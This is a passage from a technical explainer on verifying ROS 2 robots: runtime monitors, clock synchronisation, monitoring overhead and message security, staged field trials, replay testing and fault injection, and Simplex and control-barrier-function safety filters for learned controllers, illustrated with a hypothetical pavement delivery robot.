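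The limit holds only if its inputs are right, and developers often do not know the longest running time of a component that someone else wrote. Most of the research also covers only ordinary processors, although many robots use graphics processors for perception. Of the ten analytical methods that the survey compares in detail, six leave out the delay from DDS. Several research groups have written replacement executors that are easier to analyse, but some of these were built for Eloquent or Foxy, ROS 2 releases that are no longer supported.

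### Clocks that jump

Checking a property with a deadline depends on the clock. Computers normally correct their clocks over the network using the Network Time Protocol (NTP), and a large correction can appear in the trace as a sudden jump. One respondent told Caldas and colleagues to expect "a large time jump if NTP does something unexpected" and warned that with enough robots such events are certain to happen.

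The delivery robot must slow down within 0.5 seconds of an obstacle coming too close. If it takes 0.4 seconds but the clock jumps forward by 0.3 seconds in between, the timestamps are 0.7 seconds apart and the monitor wrongly reports a violation. If the robot takes 0.7 seconds and the clock jumps back by 0.3 seconds, the timestamps are 0.4 seconds apart and the monitor misses the violation.

On a single computer, a developer can measure durations with a clock that only moves forward and is unaffected by such corrections. This does not help when a laser reading comes from one computer and a speed from another, because these clocks usually start from different points. The computers then have to synchronise their clocks through NTP or the more accurate Precision Time Protocol (PTP). The same respondents recommend checking that synchronisation has settled and that the remaining differences are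 small before relying on it.

How closely clocks must agree depends on the property being checked. Measuring one-way delays in *Edge-Based QoS-Aware Adaptive Task Placement* (2026) required clocks that agreed to within a millisecond, because a message and its reply took only one to two milliseconds on the network. For the delivery robot's half-second rule, an error of a few milliseconds rarely matters. But if two clocks differ by 20 milliseconds and two events are 10 milliseconds apart, the timestamps may put the events in the wrong order. Few monitoring tools can account for this uncertainty and report an inconclusive result.

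### State hidden inside nodes

Many important variables stay inside a node, where an outside monitor cannot check them. Caldas and colleagues recommend managed life cycles for nodes. A monitor can then check that the controller never starts before localisation is active, and a tester can put every node in a known state before a test.

But "active" means only that the node is running normally. If the pavement passes two identical doorways, the localisation node may assign similar probabilities to two positions, such as 55% to one in the middle of the pavement and 45% to one 1.3 metres closer to the road. It publishes the more likely position, so the monitor's check of the one-metre limit passes, and the life cycle state is "active". The monitor receives no information about how uncertain the position is.

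One respondent in the 2024 study similarly objected that a robot may not have a single well-defined state, and that most of the important control code runs within states rather than in the transitions between them. In the respondent's view, managed life cycles therefore do little to help find most bugs.

A better remedy in this example is for the localisation node to publish its uncertainty as well. A second property could then require the robot to slow down when no position is clearly the most likely. This requires changing the node, which may be impossible if another company supplied it without source code. Publishing more data also takes computing time, and Caldas and colleagues warn that careless logging can create security holes.

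### What monitoring costs

Caldas and colleagues advise teams to decide, before choosing a monitor, how much overhead they can accept. They compare the performance the robot needs with what it achieves without monitoring. If the delivery robot must issue a command every 50 milliseconds and normally needs 42, eight milliseconds remain. A monitor that adds six milliseconds on average seems to fit, but if it sometimes adds 12, some commands will be late.

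Developers can use ros2_tracing to find out where delays occur. It adds small recording points to the ROS 2 software to log when a node publishes a message, when a callback starts and ends, and when a node changes its life-cycle state. Each recording takes on the order of microseconds. In the tool's evaluation, which Casini and colleagues summarise, it increased the average time between publishing a message and receiving it by less than 15%. On the delivery robot, the recording could show that a position waited 60 milliseconds while a callback wrote to the memory card.

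This average does not cover the slowest messages. The tool records events for later analysis but does not decide whether the robot satisfied a property. An extension, CARET, adds recording points that help find undelivered messages.

Network traffic is a separate cost. DDS sends a separate copy of each message to every subscriber, so, as Yu and colleagues explain, a monitor that subscribes to a topic adds at least

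extra traffic = message size × messages per second

Suppose the delivery robot sends 231-kilobyte camera images 30 times a second to a second computer over a link that carries 100 megabits per second. The images use 55 megabits per second. If a monitor on the second computer also subscribes to them, the total rises to 111 megabits per second, more than the link can carry. The navigation software starts to miss images, the robot detects obstacles later, and the monitor may report a violation that its own traffic helped to cause.

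In experiments by Yu and colleagues, observation tools that subscribed normally caused the original subscriber to lose 38.5% of its messages when the link was full, while ros2probe caused none to be lost. The subscribing tools also increased the traffic that nodes use to find one another by up to 2.6 times. This overhead is usually negligible for small messages such as positions. To reduce it for images and dense laser data, a developer can run the monitor on the same computer as the sensor, or publish only the number needed to check the property, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

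### Open networks and forged messages

DDS normally sends topic names and message contents unencrypted, so ros2probe can read them without subscribing. An intruder on the robot's network can also read them, and can publish messages if security is off.

This creates a new risk when a monitor can stop the robot. If an intruder publishes a false position 1.5 metres from the path while the delivery robot is crossing a road, the monitor correctly evaluates the data it receives and orders a stop, which leaves the robot in traffic. An intruder could also bypass the monitor by publishing commands directly on `/cmd_vel`.

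SROS2, a set of security tools for ROS 2, addresses both attacks. It creates keys and certificates for the robot's programs, and files listing which topics each program may read or publish. When security is turned on, DDS checks these identities and permissions and can encrypt the messages. The intruder's laptop has no valid certificate, so the robot's nodes ignore it.

SROS2's protection depends on how narrow the permissions are and how well the keys are kept secret. SROS2 also does not check whether a message is true. If an intruder takes over the localisation node, or the node miscalculates, the false positions it sends still carry a valid identity. Encryption also takes computing time. Caldas and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Breiling and colleagues in which secure channels between ROS nodes increased the average processor load by 2% to 5%, although SROS2 may perform differently.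 Encryption would also prevent ros2probe from reading the traffic, so an operator may have to choose between the two.

Several respondents found the wording of the security guideline confusing, and some wanted a clearer explanation of the SROS tools. One expert relied instead on a router with a firewall that updates itself. This reduces attacks from the internet but does not stop attacks from a device already on the robot's network. Keeping the robot off the internet is also less practical for a delivery robot that an operator supervises from a depot.

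### Two challenges without a guideline

Caldas and colleagues compared their guidelines with nine open challenges from earlier surveys. They found at least a partial match for seven: missing formal specifications, creating field tests, isolating tests from normal operation, defining oracles, security and privacy, monitoring internal states, and imprecise traces. They found no match for richer reactions to violations or for distributed monitoring, in which monitors on several computers check a property together.

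Paltrinieri and Ferrando's 2026 extension of ROSMonitoring partly meets the need for richer reactions, since it can reject goals and request their cancellation. It cannot return a node to an earlier state after a violation, which the 2024 respondents also wanted, or explain violations, which the earlier surveys listed as a missing feature.

Progress on distributed monitoring is harder to find. Consider the property "when the operator at the depot presses stop, the robot slows to 0.1 m/s within half a second". The depot's computer records the button press and the robot's computer records the speed, so neither has the complete trace. Both computers could send their records to a single monitor at the depot, but if the connection fails just after the operator presses the button, the robot never receives the command and the monitor receives no speeds.

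An engineer can split the property instead. A monitor on the robot checks that it slows down within 0.3 seconds of receiving a stop command, and a monitor at the depot checks that the robot confirms the command within 0.2 seconds. Each monitor can reach a verdict from its own data, even if the connection fails. If both properties hold, the original one does too, because the robot must have received the command before confirming it. However, the depot monitor raises a false alarm when the confirmation is late but the robot slowed down in time. Some properties can't be split this neatly, and the engineer has to find the split by hand.

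The current tools do not automate this step. Each monitor in the 2026 version of ROSMonitoring sends its events to a single oracle. An extension of ros2_tracing can reconstruct the path of a message across several computers, but only after the run, and developers have to mark the less direct connections themselves. TILDE, another tool in the survey by Casini and colleagues, works during operation. It publishes a small tracking message with each original message, and a node at the end of the chain reports missed deadlines. In the stop button example, TILDE could report that the command took too long to reach the motor node, but not whether the robot slowed down.

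## Testing robots in the field

A runtime monitor checks only what the robot happens to do. If nobody steps in front of a delivery robot, its monitor provides no evidence about how the robot brakes for people. In a field test, engineers create the situation themselves, or take it from a recording, and observe how the robot responds.

### Where a test runs and on which copy

*A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques* (Bertolino et al., 2021) classifies 79 studies by where the test takes place and whether it uses the software in service.

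- **Ex-vivo testing** takes place in the laboratory with data from the field. For example, an engineer feeds yesterday's laser scans into the localisation node on a desktop computer.
- **Offline testing** takes place in the field on a separate copy of the system. A new version of the controller might run on the delivery robot's computer and receive live data, while the old version continues to steer.
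- **Online testing** takes place in the field on the operating system itself. Between two deliveries, a tester might push a mannequin into the path of the working robot.

A robot can stay connected to a network during an "offline" test in this sense. Online tests are the most realistic, but they can easily interfere with normal work. Bertolino and colleagues found many online techniques and few of the other two kinds. However, much of this research concerns web services, where a failed test might produce an error message. A failed robot test on a pavement might injure someone, so robot developers have more reason to begin with recordings and copies.

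Some activities are harder to classify. Suppose the delivery robot carries real parcels to customers while an operator walks beside it. This pilot can include online tests, runtime verification and a usability study. The drives are online tests if the team planned them to check something, such as whether the robot can find unfamiliar doors. Using a monitor only to check ordinary deliveries is runtime verification, and asking customers what they thought of the robot is a usability study. Bertolino and colleagues exclude runtime verification and usability studies from their survey.

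A test drive on the real pavement before the service opens is harder to classify, because no robot is in service yet. It resembles an offline test, since no customer depends on the result. A test on a course in the depot yard is in-house even though it is outdoors, because engineers arranged the surroundings. It becomes ex-vivo if they base the course on recordings of the street.

### Keeping a test away from normal operation

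A separate copy of a controller can still affect the real robot. If the copy keeps the original topic names, it also publishes on `/cmd_vel`, and the motors receive commands from both controllers. Remapping the copy's output to another topic prevents this. For tests with recorded data, the developer can also give the test nodes a different ROS 2 domain number so that they do not discover the robot's nodes.

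The copy of the controller also uses the same processor as the working one. If the working controller has eight milliseconds to spare in each 50-millisecond period, the copy could use them up and make the working controller late. Running a copy can also have effects beyond the robot. For example, a copy of the delivery software might send a customer a message that a parcel has arrived, unless the developer connects it to a dummy messaging service.

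An online test runs on the system in use, so it can't be isolated by running it on a separate copy. Bertolino and colleagues describe techniques that alternate tests with normal operation, or hold back requests to a component until its test has finished. With the second technique, the dispatch program could queue "drive to number 14" while the delivery robot is parked, until a test of the map service ends. But holding back laser scans from the Collision Monitor while the robot is moving would be dangerous.

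### Ten months with a disinfection robot

*Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) documents how the company Kelo tested a ROS-based robot between June 2020 and April 2021. The robot disinfects rooms with six ultraviolet lamps. Overexposure to this light is harmful, so cameras monitor all directions for people, and the software turns the lamps off when someone is near. The study draws on test documents, recordings and interviews with three developers.

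Kelo's developers ran exploratory tests two or three times a week without a formal plan. One developer tried to make the robot fail, for example by adding awkward waypoints to its route. The team fixed some faults on the spot and added useful cases to its endurance tests. Those tests ran full-time for a week on features that were already fairly stable. The developers used them to measure how long disinfection took, look for components that failed under continuous use, and check that nobody could receive too much ultraviolet light.

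The endurance tests introduced difficulties gradually. The robot first stood still at a measured distance from a poster or a real person. Next, a desk or wall hid part of the person, and in further tests the robot turned or drove. Other tests covered navigation, and the last ones combined navigation, person detection and disinfection.

Testing every combination of distance, angle, posture and obstacle would have taken too long, so the engineers grouped conditions they expected to have the same effect, a technique called equivalence partitioning. For distance, they drew up a table of sensors and marked the distances at which each should detect a person reliably, those at which it would probably fail, and those at which they were unsure. They concentrated on the uncertain distances and their boundaries, where they would learn the most from testing.

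The written person-detection tests still covered a narrow range of conditions. They all took place in the same room, in natural light, with one person to detect. Good results would therefore give little evidence that the robot could detect two people in a corridor at night.

Ortega and colleagues analysed 238 reported runs. The failures involved navigation, unusual movements, perception, wheels, device drivers, localisation and communication, and some came from the test equipment. The 16 formal incident reports overwhelmingly concerned hardware, while the reports on individual runs mostly described software failures. Reading only the incident reports would therefore have given a misleading picture of the robot's problems.

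Dividing the failures by 238 would not give a failure rate for ordinary use either, because the developers chose many of the runs to provoke failures. They also tried variations beyond those in their written procedures, often in response to something unexpected.

Record-keeping was the weakest part of the campaign. The list of recordings had 1,656 files, but only six test reports named their recordings. Developers usually matched the rest by date and time, but more than 200 recordings could not be linked to any test. Kelo had built a tool to connect requirements, tests and faults, but the small team used it only occasionally because entering the data by hand took too long.

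### A trial of the delivery robot

A team could test the delivery robot on the pavement in a similar way, first setting operating limits such as dry daylight, a 100-metre stretch without crossings, and a top speed of 0.5 m/s. A monitor can check the robot's speed and position, but a person has to judge whether the pavement is dry enough.

The team then lists the hazards. Kelo used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers identify how each component could fail and rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number. On scales from 1 to 10, a position estimate that freezes while the robot is moving might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. A monitor that checks the age of the latest position makes this failure easier to detect, so the detection rating might fall to 2 and the product to 54. Because the ratings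 are estimates, engineers can use the product to decide which hazard to address first, but it does not measure the probability of an accident.

A safety operator walks beside the robot with a stop button. Suppose the operator takes one second to react and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². At full speed, the robot travels 1.5 metres before it starts to brake and another 56 centimetres before it stops. If it is 30 degrees off course, it ends up 1.03 metres to the side, past its limit even if it started in the middle of the path. At 0.5 m/s and the same angle, it moves only 28 centimetres sideways. The operator is therefore a reasonable safeguard at low speed, but at full speed the robot needs an automatic one.

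The operator also needs to know what the robot is doing. If the robot announces its faults and current state aloud, the operator can watch the pavement instead of a screen.

The trial can then proceed in stages:

| Stage | Surroundings | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot, with posters and staff at measured distances | Stationary |
| 2 | Closed yard, with mannequins and then staff | 0.5 m/s |
| 3 | Quiet pavement in the early morning | 0.5 m/s |
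| 4 | The same pavement at busy times | 0.5 m/s |
| 5 | The same pavement at busy times | Rising in steps to 1.5 m/s |
| 6 | Deliveries to customers | 1.5 m/s |

From stage 3 onwards, the team changes one main condition at a time, so if the robot starts to fail at stage 4, the crowd is the first thing to investigate. How many successful runs justify moving to the next stage is a statistical question that depends on the failure rate the operator is prepared to accept.

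The team should write its stopping rules before the first run, because a near miss is easy to dismiss when a launch date is close. A run might end whenever the operator presses the stop button, the position data are more than 0.2 seconds old, or the recording stops. The whole trial might be suspended if the robot touches a person, strays more than one metre from its path, or does not respond to the stop button. After a software change, the robot should repeat any earlier test stages that the change could affect.

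The results of a field trial should include every time the operator pressed the stop button. If the operator stops the robot ten times and nobody is hurt, the trial has shown that the robot is safe under those conditions with an attentive operator, but not that it would have been safe without one.

Kelo's developers recorded only the topics relevant to each test. This saves storage space, but the data needed to explain an unexpected failure may be on a topic that nobody recorded. For the delivery robot, the team would want to record the laser scans, wheel odometry, position estimates, planned path, commands, node states, verdicts and button presses, along with the software version and settings. Camera images of 231 kilobytes, sent 30 times a second, take up about 25 gigabytes an hour, so the team might keep them only for the minute before an incident. A separate camera on a tripod can measure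 the robot's true position.

### Replaying a failure

Suppose at stage 4 the robot passes a queue outside a bakery and the operator presses the button. The tripod camera shows the robot 1.2 metres to the right of its path, with its centre over the road. The robot's own estimate of its distance from the path is 0.3 metres, so the monitor reports no violation.

The two measurements began to differ when the robot reached the queue, whose outer edge was 0.9 metres from the wall. The localisation node appears to have mistaken the row of people for the wall and placed the robot 0.9 metres too far left.

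To test this explanation, an engineer replays the recorded scans and odometry into the localisation node on a desktop computer. The replay leaves out the recorded position estimates, because the node has to calculate new ones. It must also start from the same preconditions, which Chur and colleagues say include the robot's initial pose, its belief about that pose, the map and the configuration. If the new estimates contain the same 0.9-metre error, the engineer can change how the node recognises walls and replay the same 20 seconds until the estimates agree with the tripod camera.

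Developers can then turn the recording into a permanent test. ROS Index's *Replay Testing* page describes a ROS 2 package that replays recordings into a developer's nodes, records what they publish and checks it with ordinary unit tests. The package can also repeat a replay with different parameter values and run automatically after each code change. In this example, the test could require every position estimate to be within ten centimetres of the tripod camera's measurement.

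Some failures do not recur when an engineer replays the recorded data. If the robot's position was wrong because its overloaded processor produced the estimate late, a faster desktop computer may produce it on time. The engineer then has to look for the delay in the recorded timestamps or replay the data on the robot's own computer under a similar load.

Replay also cannot show how the world would have reacted to a different command. Suppose the engineer changes the controller, and during the replay it turns left at 0.4 radians per second where the old one drove straight on. The next scan in the recording still comes from the old route. At a forward speed of *v* and a turning rate of *ω*, the sideways distance between the old and new routes after a short time *t* is roughly

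½ *v* *ω* *t*²

At 1.5 m/s, the recorded position and the position the new controller would have reached differ by 7.5 centimetres after half a second and 30 centimetres after a full second. From then on, the controller is responding to measurements taken where the robot would not have been. Because the recorded robot keeps drifting right whatever the new controller does, the controller may order sharper and sharper turns, which can make a good correction look like a failure.

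The people in the recording do not react to the new controller either. Someone may have stepped out of the queue because the old controller kept the robot moving. If the new controller had stopped the robot, that person might have stayed in the queue or walked in front of the robot. An engineer can build a simulation from the recording in which the robot's position and scans change with its commands, but the pedestrians then behave according to the engineer's assumptions. Replay therefore provides good evidence about perception, localisation and the first command that differs from the old controller's. To test what happens after that command, the team needs a simulation or another drive.

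Engineers can still use a recording to test new situations by altering its sensor data, as in the work on autonomous vehicles that Bertolino and colleagues cite. In the delivery robot's recording, an engineer could move the queue 20 centimetres further from the wall. The change has to be consistent across sensors, or the test will present the robot with a situation that could not occur.

### Deciding whether a test passed

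In the bakery test, the tripod camera acted as the oracle, the reference for judging whether the robot behaved correctly. Often no such reference exists, which makes correctness hard to judge. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. Kelo's developers did not always know at first what result to require, so they began by collecting performance data that they could later use to set thresholds for acceptable performance. Ortega and colleagues also found that a single pass or fail might not describe a run correctly, because several components contribute to the outcome. For example, a disinfection robot could finish every room on time but fail to detect someone in one of them.

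Runtime monitors can serve as oracles that check the robot's response to the situation a test creates against requirements that engineers have already formalised. A team can use the same property, such as "always |*e*| ≤ 1 m", in simulation, in replay and on the pavement. Using a separate monitor for each requirement shows which ones the robot violated.

During a trial, the monitor should calculate *e* from the tripod camera, not from the robot's own position estimate. If the mannequin never comes within 0.8 metres in a test of the half-second obstacle rule, the test should count as invalid, not passed. The team also needs to agree beforehand how to treat a test that ends while the verdict is still "not yet decided".

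Metamorphic testing is useful when engineers do not know the right answer but do know how two answers should be related. If an engineer mirrors the laser scan, the map and the wheel movements from left to right, the estimated position should be mirrored too. Bertolino and colleagues describe a technique that captures executions in the field and runs related inputs through a copy of the system in a sandbox, isolated from the real one. Such a test could reveal a sign error in the localisation node without any reference position. It would probably not reveal the bakery fault, because the node would wrongly match the queue to a wall in both the original and mirrored runs, and the two estimates would still be related as expected.

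Human observers remain necessary for requirements such as "do not startle pedestrians". But Stadler, Biffl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Unified Field-Testing and Monitoring for Safe and Secure Robotic Applications* that field tests often rely heavily on human observation and may miss critical problems. Their proposed framework, SMURF, combines structured, guided tests with monitors that adapt to the data each test requires. It builds on earlier work on field-testing drones and extends that work to ROS-based robots.

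For the delivery robot, such a framework could show the tester where to place the mannequin, start the monitor for the half-second rule and record the laser at its full rate. For a battery test, it could record the motor current instead. It could also attach the recording and verdict to the right test case, so testers would not have to do the manual matching that caused Kelo so much trouble. Stadler and colleagues present initial concepts, so whether guided tests find more faults than informal ones is still an open question.

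### Injecting faults and fuzzing

Some faults occur too rarely for engineers to wait for them, so in fault injection they cause a fault deliberately and observe how the system copes. On the delivery robot, they could delay every position estimate by 0.3 seconds, discard one laser scan in three, or disconnect the scanner during a drive. These tests check the monitors and emergency responses as well as the navigation software. If the robot keeps driving after the scanner stops sending data, a monitor or an emergency response has failed.

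Bertolino and colleagues describe a similar technique for web services. Testers first send corrupted inputs to one service alone, then connect it to the larger system and observe how the faults spread. Roboticists can test in the same order. Testing the localisation node alone shows whether it rejects bad scans, and testing the whole robot shows what the controller does when the node stops publishing.

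Fuzzing automates the search by generating large numbers of unusual or invalid inputs. Seulbae Kim and Taesoo Kim applied it to ROS 2 with RoboFuzz, published in 2022. Earlier fuzzers mostly checked for memory errors and crashes. RoboFuzz altered messages according to their data types and used oracles to detect incorrect behaviour, such as violations of a specification or of physical laws, and differences between a simulated robot and a real one. It found 30 previously unknown bugs in ROS 2 and four robotic systems, including faults that do not crash a program. Developers had acknowledged 25 of the bugs and fixed six by publication.

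Some practitioners object that injected faults differ from those that occur in the field, and that causing faults on a working robot adds danger. Kelo's experience partly supports the first objection, because its problems included wheel failures and faulty test equipment, which a software team inventing its own faults might not think of. Fault injection is better at showing how a robot handles a known fault than at discovering unknown ones. Engineers can make the faults more realistic by taking them from recordings, such as by reproducing the exact pattern of delays from a failed run.

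The danger is easier to reduce, because engineers can try each fault in simulation first and then on an isolated robot. For the 0.3-second delay, they could run the test on a simulated pavement, then on the real robot with its wheels off the ground, and then in the closed yard at 0.5 m/s. At that speed, the robot travels 15 centimetres before a position reaches the controller, compared with 45 centimetres at full speed. If the robot leaves its path in the yard, the team finds the problem without endangering passers-by.

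## Fallback controllers and safety filters for learned controllers

A learned controller is a neural network trained on data or rewards. Field tests and injected faults show how it responds in the situations engineers try, but it has no written steering rule they could use to predict how it will respond in others. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) had a learned controller fly a drone in a figure of eight. The drone usually stayed close to the loop but occasionally strayed dangerously far from it.

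Engineers can still use such a controller if something simpler limits what it can do. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The monitor has the robot's state, such as its position and heading, to within a known error.
2. The monitor's model bounds where the next command can take the robot.
3. A fallback controller, simple enough to analyse, can recover from every state in a certified region.
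4. The switch to the fallback comes in time.

If all four hold and the robot starts inside the region, it stays safe whatever the network outputs, because the monitor accepts a command only if the robot will still be in the region afterwards, where the fallback can always take over. "Safe" here means only that the robot satisfies the property for which engineers certified the region, such as the one-metre limit.

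Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains fallback controllers with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but cannot verify a fast one. They can run the fast one, prevent it from adding or changing items, and check that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, they use the slow program. A robot's command is harder to check because often nobody can tell whether it is correct. But an incorrect command is acceptable if the robot can still recover after carrying it out. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has its own elaborate flight software and a simpler second controller derived from the Boeing 747. The elaborate software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler controller can handle.

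### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applies this idea with an uncertified main controller, a fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module hands control to the fallback until the robot has recovered, rather than rejecting single commands as some monitors do.

The fallback's region of attraction is the set of states from which it always brings the robot back to its path. For the delivery robot, a state consists of its sideways distance *e* from the path and its heading angle *θ*. A robot 0.7 metres from its path may be in the region if it is heading back, while one at 0.5 metres may be outside it if it is heading steeply away.

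A fallback controller can return a robot to its path but break the safety limit on the way. A robot that starts 0.9 metres from the path and is heading outward might swing out to 1.2 metres before the fallback brings it back. Its starting state is in the region of attraction, but the recovery breaks the one-metre limit. Engineers therefore remove every state from which a recovery would cross the limit, and the decision module uses the remaining states.

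In each control period, the decision module predicts the state that the main controller's command would produce. Suppose the delivery robot is 60 centimetres from its path and moving away from it at full speed, at an angle of 30 degrees. After 50 milliseconds, the command would put it about 64 centimetres away. If that predicted state is in the safe region, the motors receive the command. If not, the fallback takes over while the robot is still 60 centimetres away, in a state that passed the check one period earlier.

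Switching back needs a stricter rule. If the network regained control as soon as the robot re-entered the region, the robot might drive straight out again, and rapid switching can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. One solution is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback stays in control. Another is a smaller inner region that the robot must reach before the network regains control. For example, the delivery robot might switch to the fallback at 60 centimetres and return to the network only at 20.

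### Control barrier functions

A safety filter leaves the main controller in charge and changes its commands only as far as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the delivery robot has to stay half a metre from a stationary obstacle straight ahead, a suitable function is

*b* = distance − 0.5 m

and the filter can enforce the rule

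speed ≤ 1 s⁻¹ × *b*

At a distance of 1.2 metres, *b* is 0.7 metres and the rule allows up to 0.7 m/s. If the network requests 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.7 m/s. A request for 0.5 m/s passes unchanged.

The rule works because the permitted speed shrinks with the margin. At 0.7 m/s, the robot covers 3.5 centimetres before the next command, which is 5% of its 70-centimetre margin. It can never use more than 5% of the remaining margin between commands, so the margin never reaches zero.

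Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, give the general form. The filter chooses the command *u* that solves

minimise |*u* − *u*<sub>requested</sub>|² subject to d*b*/d*t* + *α*(*b*) ≥ 0

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. In the example, *α*(*b*) is simply 1 s⁻¹ × *b*. The condition limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the minimisation keeps the command as close as possible to the request. For a robot that can also steer, the closest safe command may be a slight turn at almost the same speed.

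The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. This matters little when the robot approaches a visible obstacle from far away. The rule starts to slow a robot travelling at full speed when it is two metres from the obstacle, and the braking it requires never exceeds 1.5 m/s², which is within the 2 m/s² that the brakes can deliver. But suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van one metre ahead. The rule allows only 0.5 m/s at that distance, but the brakes can reduce the speed by just 0.1 m/s in one control period. The robot needs 56 centimetres to stop and has only 50 centimetres before it breaks the half-metre clearance, so no filter can prevent the violation.

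To account for braking, the barrier has to include speed:

*b* = distance − 0.5 m − *v*²/(2*a*)

A robot that decelerates at 2 m/s² can drive at 1.4 m/s at most if an obstacle may appear one metre ahead. It must already be within this limit when the obstacle appears.

If a filter's safety rule conflicts with the limits of the motors, the minimisation has no solution, so the filter has no safe command to send. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that let engineers rule out this conflict in advance for certain systems with linear equations of motion. Wheeled robots with steering generally fall outside this class.

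Filters can also leave a robot stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows that a filter can create resting points that the original controller did not have, and that some of them attract the robot from nearby states. If a bicycle lies across the pavement and the network keeps outputting "straight ahead", the delivery robot slowly approaches the half-metre boundary and stays there. A Simplex fallback could have the same problem if its only action is to stop, but a fallback that follows a path keeps the robot moving.

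### Filters on robots with learned controllers

Because a filter acts on commands, developers can add it to a learned controller without retraining the network. The guide dog robot in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* has a filter that reads the laser data directly and removes the parts of a velocity command that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. The robot needs this filter because its cameras have blind spots at the sides and its learned controller may pass close to obstacles to leave more room for the person it guides.

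*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) combines two barriers to keep the robot away from mapped obstacles and out of areas it has not yet mapped. A drone with this filter touched no obstacles in several indoor flights.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that receives only camera images. The experimenters ran 180 episodes on a real wheeled robot, ten for each combination of controller, filter setting and environment. The filter raised the share of collision-free runs for the different controllers, including a learned one that hit a moving obstacle when unfiltered. The filter took 9.2 milliseconds per image on the robot's own computer. Because the filter is itself a learned model, trained in simulation, the results are evidence that it helps but don't provide the guarantee that comes from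 an analysed barrier and a known state.

A third approach, blending, takes a weighted average of the main controller's and the fallback's commands, with more weight on the fallback as danger increases. This avoids abrupt changes, but the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a lamp post and the other steers right, the average drives the robot into it.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) prefer Simplex to blending and safety filters. They argue that blending is hard to prove safe, that filters can make commands fluctuate rapidly near the boundary as the safety rule switches on and off, and that a filter's optimisation may take an unpredictable amount of time. The timing objection is weaker for robots with simple equations of motion. The dual-barrier filter, for example,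 solves at most a small set of linear equations in each control period.

### An undertrained controller in simulation

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, tested Simplex in ROS 2 with the Gazebo simulator. They used the same one-metre limit, but with a simulated Husky robot that had a top speed of 1 m/s. They trained a network on recorded drives by three standard ROS 2 controllers. They stopped training a second version early so that it would drive unsafely.

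The fallback used pure pursuit, a simple method that steers towards a point on the path, here one metre ahead, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. To find its region of attraction, the team simulated 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. A run counted as a recovery if the robot stayed within ten centimetres of the path for 1.5 seconds. Some starts led to oscillations that did not settle in time, so the team shrank the region to exclude them. Starting from the remaining states, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The team then subtracted five centimetres from this distance, which is how far the robot can travel in one control period, so that the decision module could check the current state without predicting the next one.

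Each controller drove 30 times around a 70-metre track with right-angled corners:

| Controller on the square track | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained network | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
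| Regulated Pure Pursuit | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the one-metre limit, which both had broken without it. Even the fully trained network needed this protection.

The result is weaker evidence for the certified region. With the undertrained network, the robot deviated by up to 0.936 metres, about 26 centimetres more than the predicted maximum of 0.681. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which created worse situations than those in their analysis. Even a large number of simulated recoveries can't rule out a bad case that none of them included. The premise that the fallback recovers from every state in the region was false on this track, and the robot stayed within one metre because the predicted maximum happened to leave a margin of 32 centimetres.

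The protection also reduced the undertrained network's average speed by 38%, leaving it barely faster than the fallback alone. One cause was the dwell time of 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in the simulations. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 metres in that time, and the sides of the track were only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so after an intervention at a corner it drove most of the next side under the fallback. On a gently curving track, the fully trained network lost almost no speed.

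Regulated Pure Pursuit, a standard controller that slows down in bends, was nearly twice as fast as either Simplex combination and stayed within 0.734 metres. An operator who only needed a robot to follow this track would have had no reason to use a network. Simplex makes sense if the network is better at something the standard controller does badly, but the comparison included no such task. The team also drove a physical Husky using the undertrained network with Simplex, but published only a video of it and no measurements.

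### From the ideal model to the real robot

Jäger and colleagues (2026) replaced the sampled recoveries with proofs. They used reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every possible motion from a group of starting states. Their algorithm divides the combinations of *e* and *θ* into cells. If the set calculated for a cell stays within the one-metre limit and ends in a small core region from which the robot is certain to converge, the algorithm adds the cell to the safe region. Otherwise, it splits the cell and tries again. The analysis took about 100 minutes per controller configuration on a laptop.

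The safe region also depends on how sharply the path bends, so the algorithm calculates a separate region for each range of curvature. During the drive, the decision module estimates the curvatures ahead and accepts only states that are safe for all of them. This gives the network more freedom on a nearly straight pavement than a single region valid for every possible bend would.

The two fallbacks were versions of Regulated Pure Pursuit. One drove at up to 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovered faster. The decision module could begin a recovery with the slower one and change to the faster one as the robot approached its path. It returned control to the main controller when the robot reached the core region, without a fixed dwell time.

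The team created danger by reversing the main controller's turning commands, so that it steered away from the path. They did this in an ideal model, in Gazebo and on a real robot.

In the ideal model, where the robot followed exactly the equations that the proofs assume, predicting one control period ahead was enough. The largest deviation in four series of 1,000 runs was 0.982 metres.

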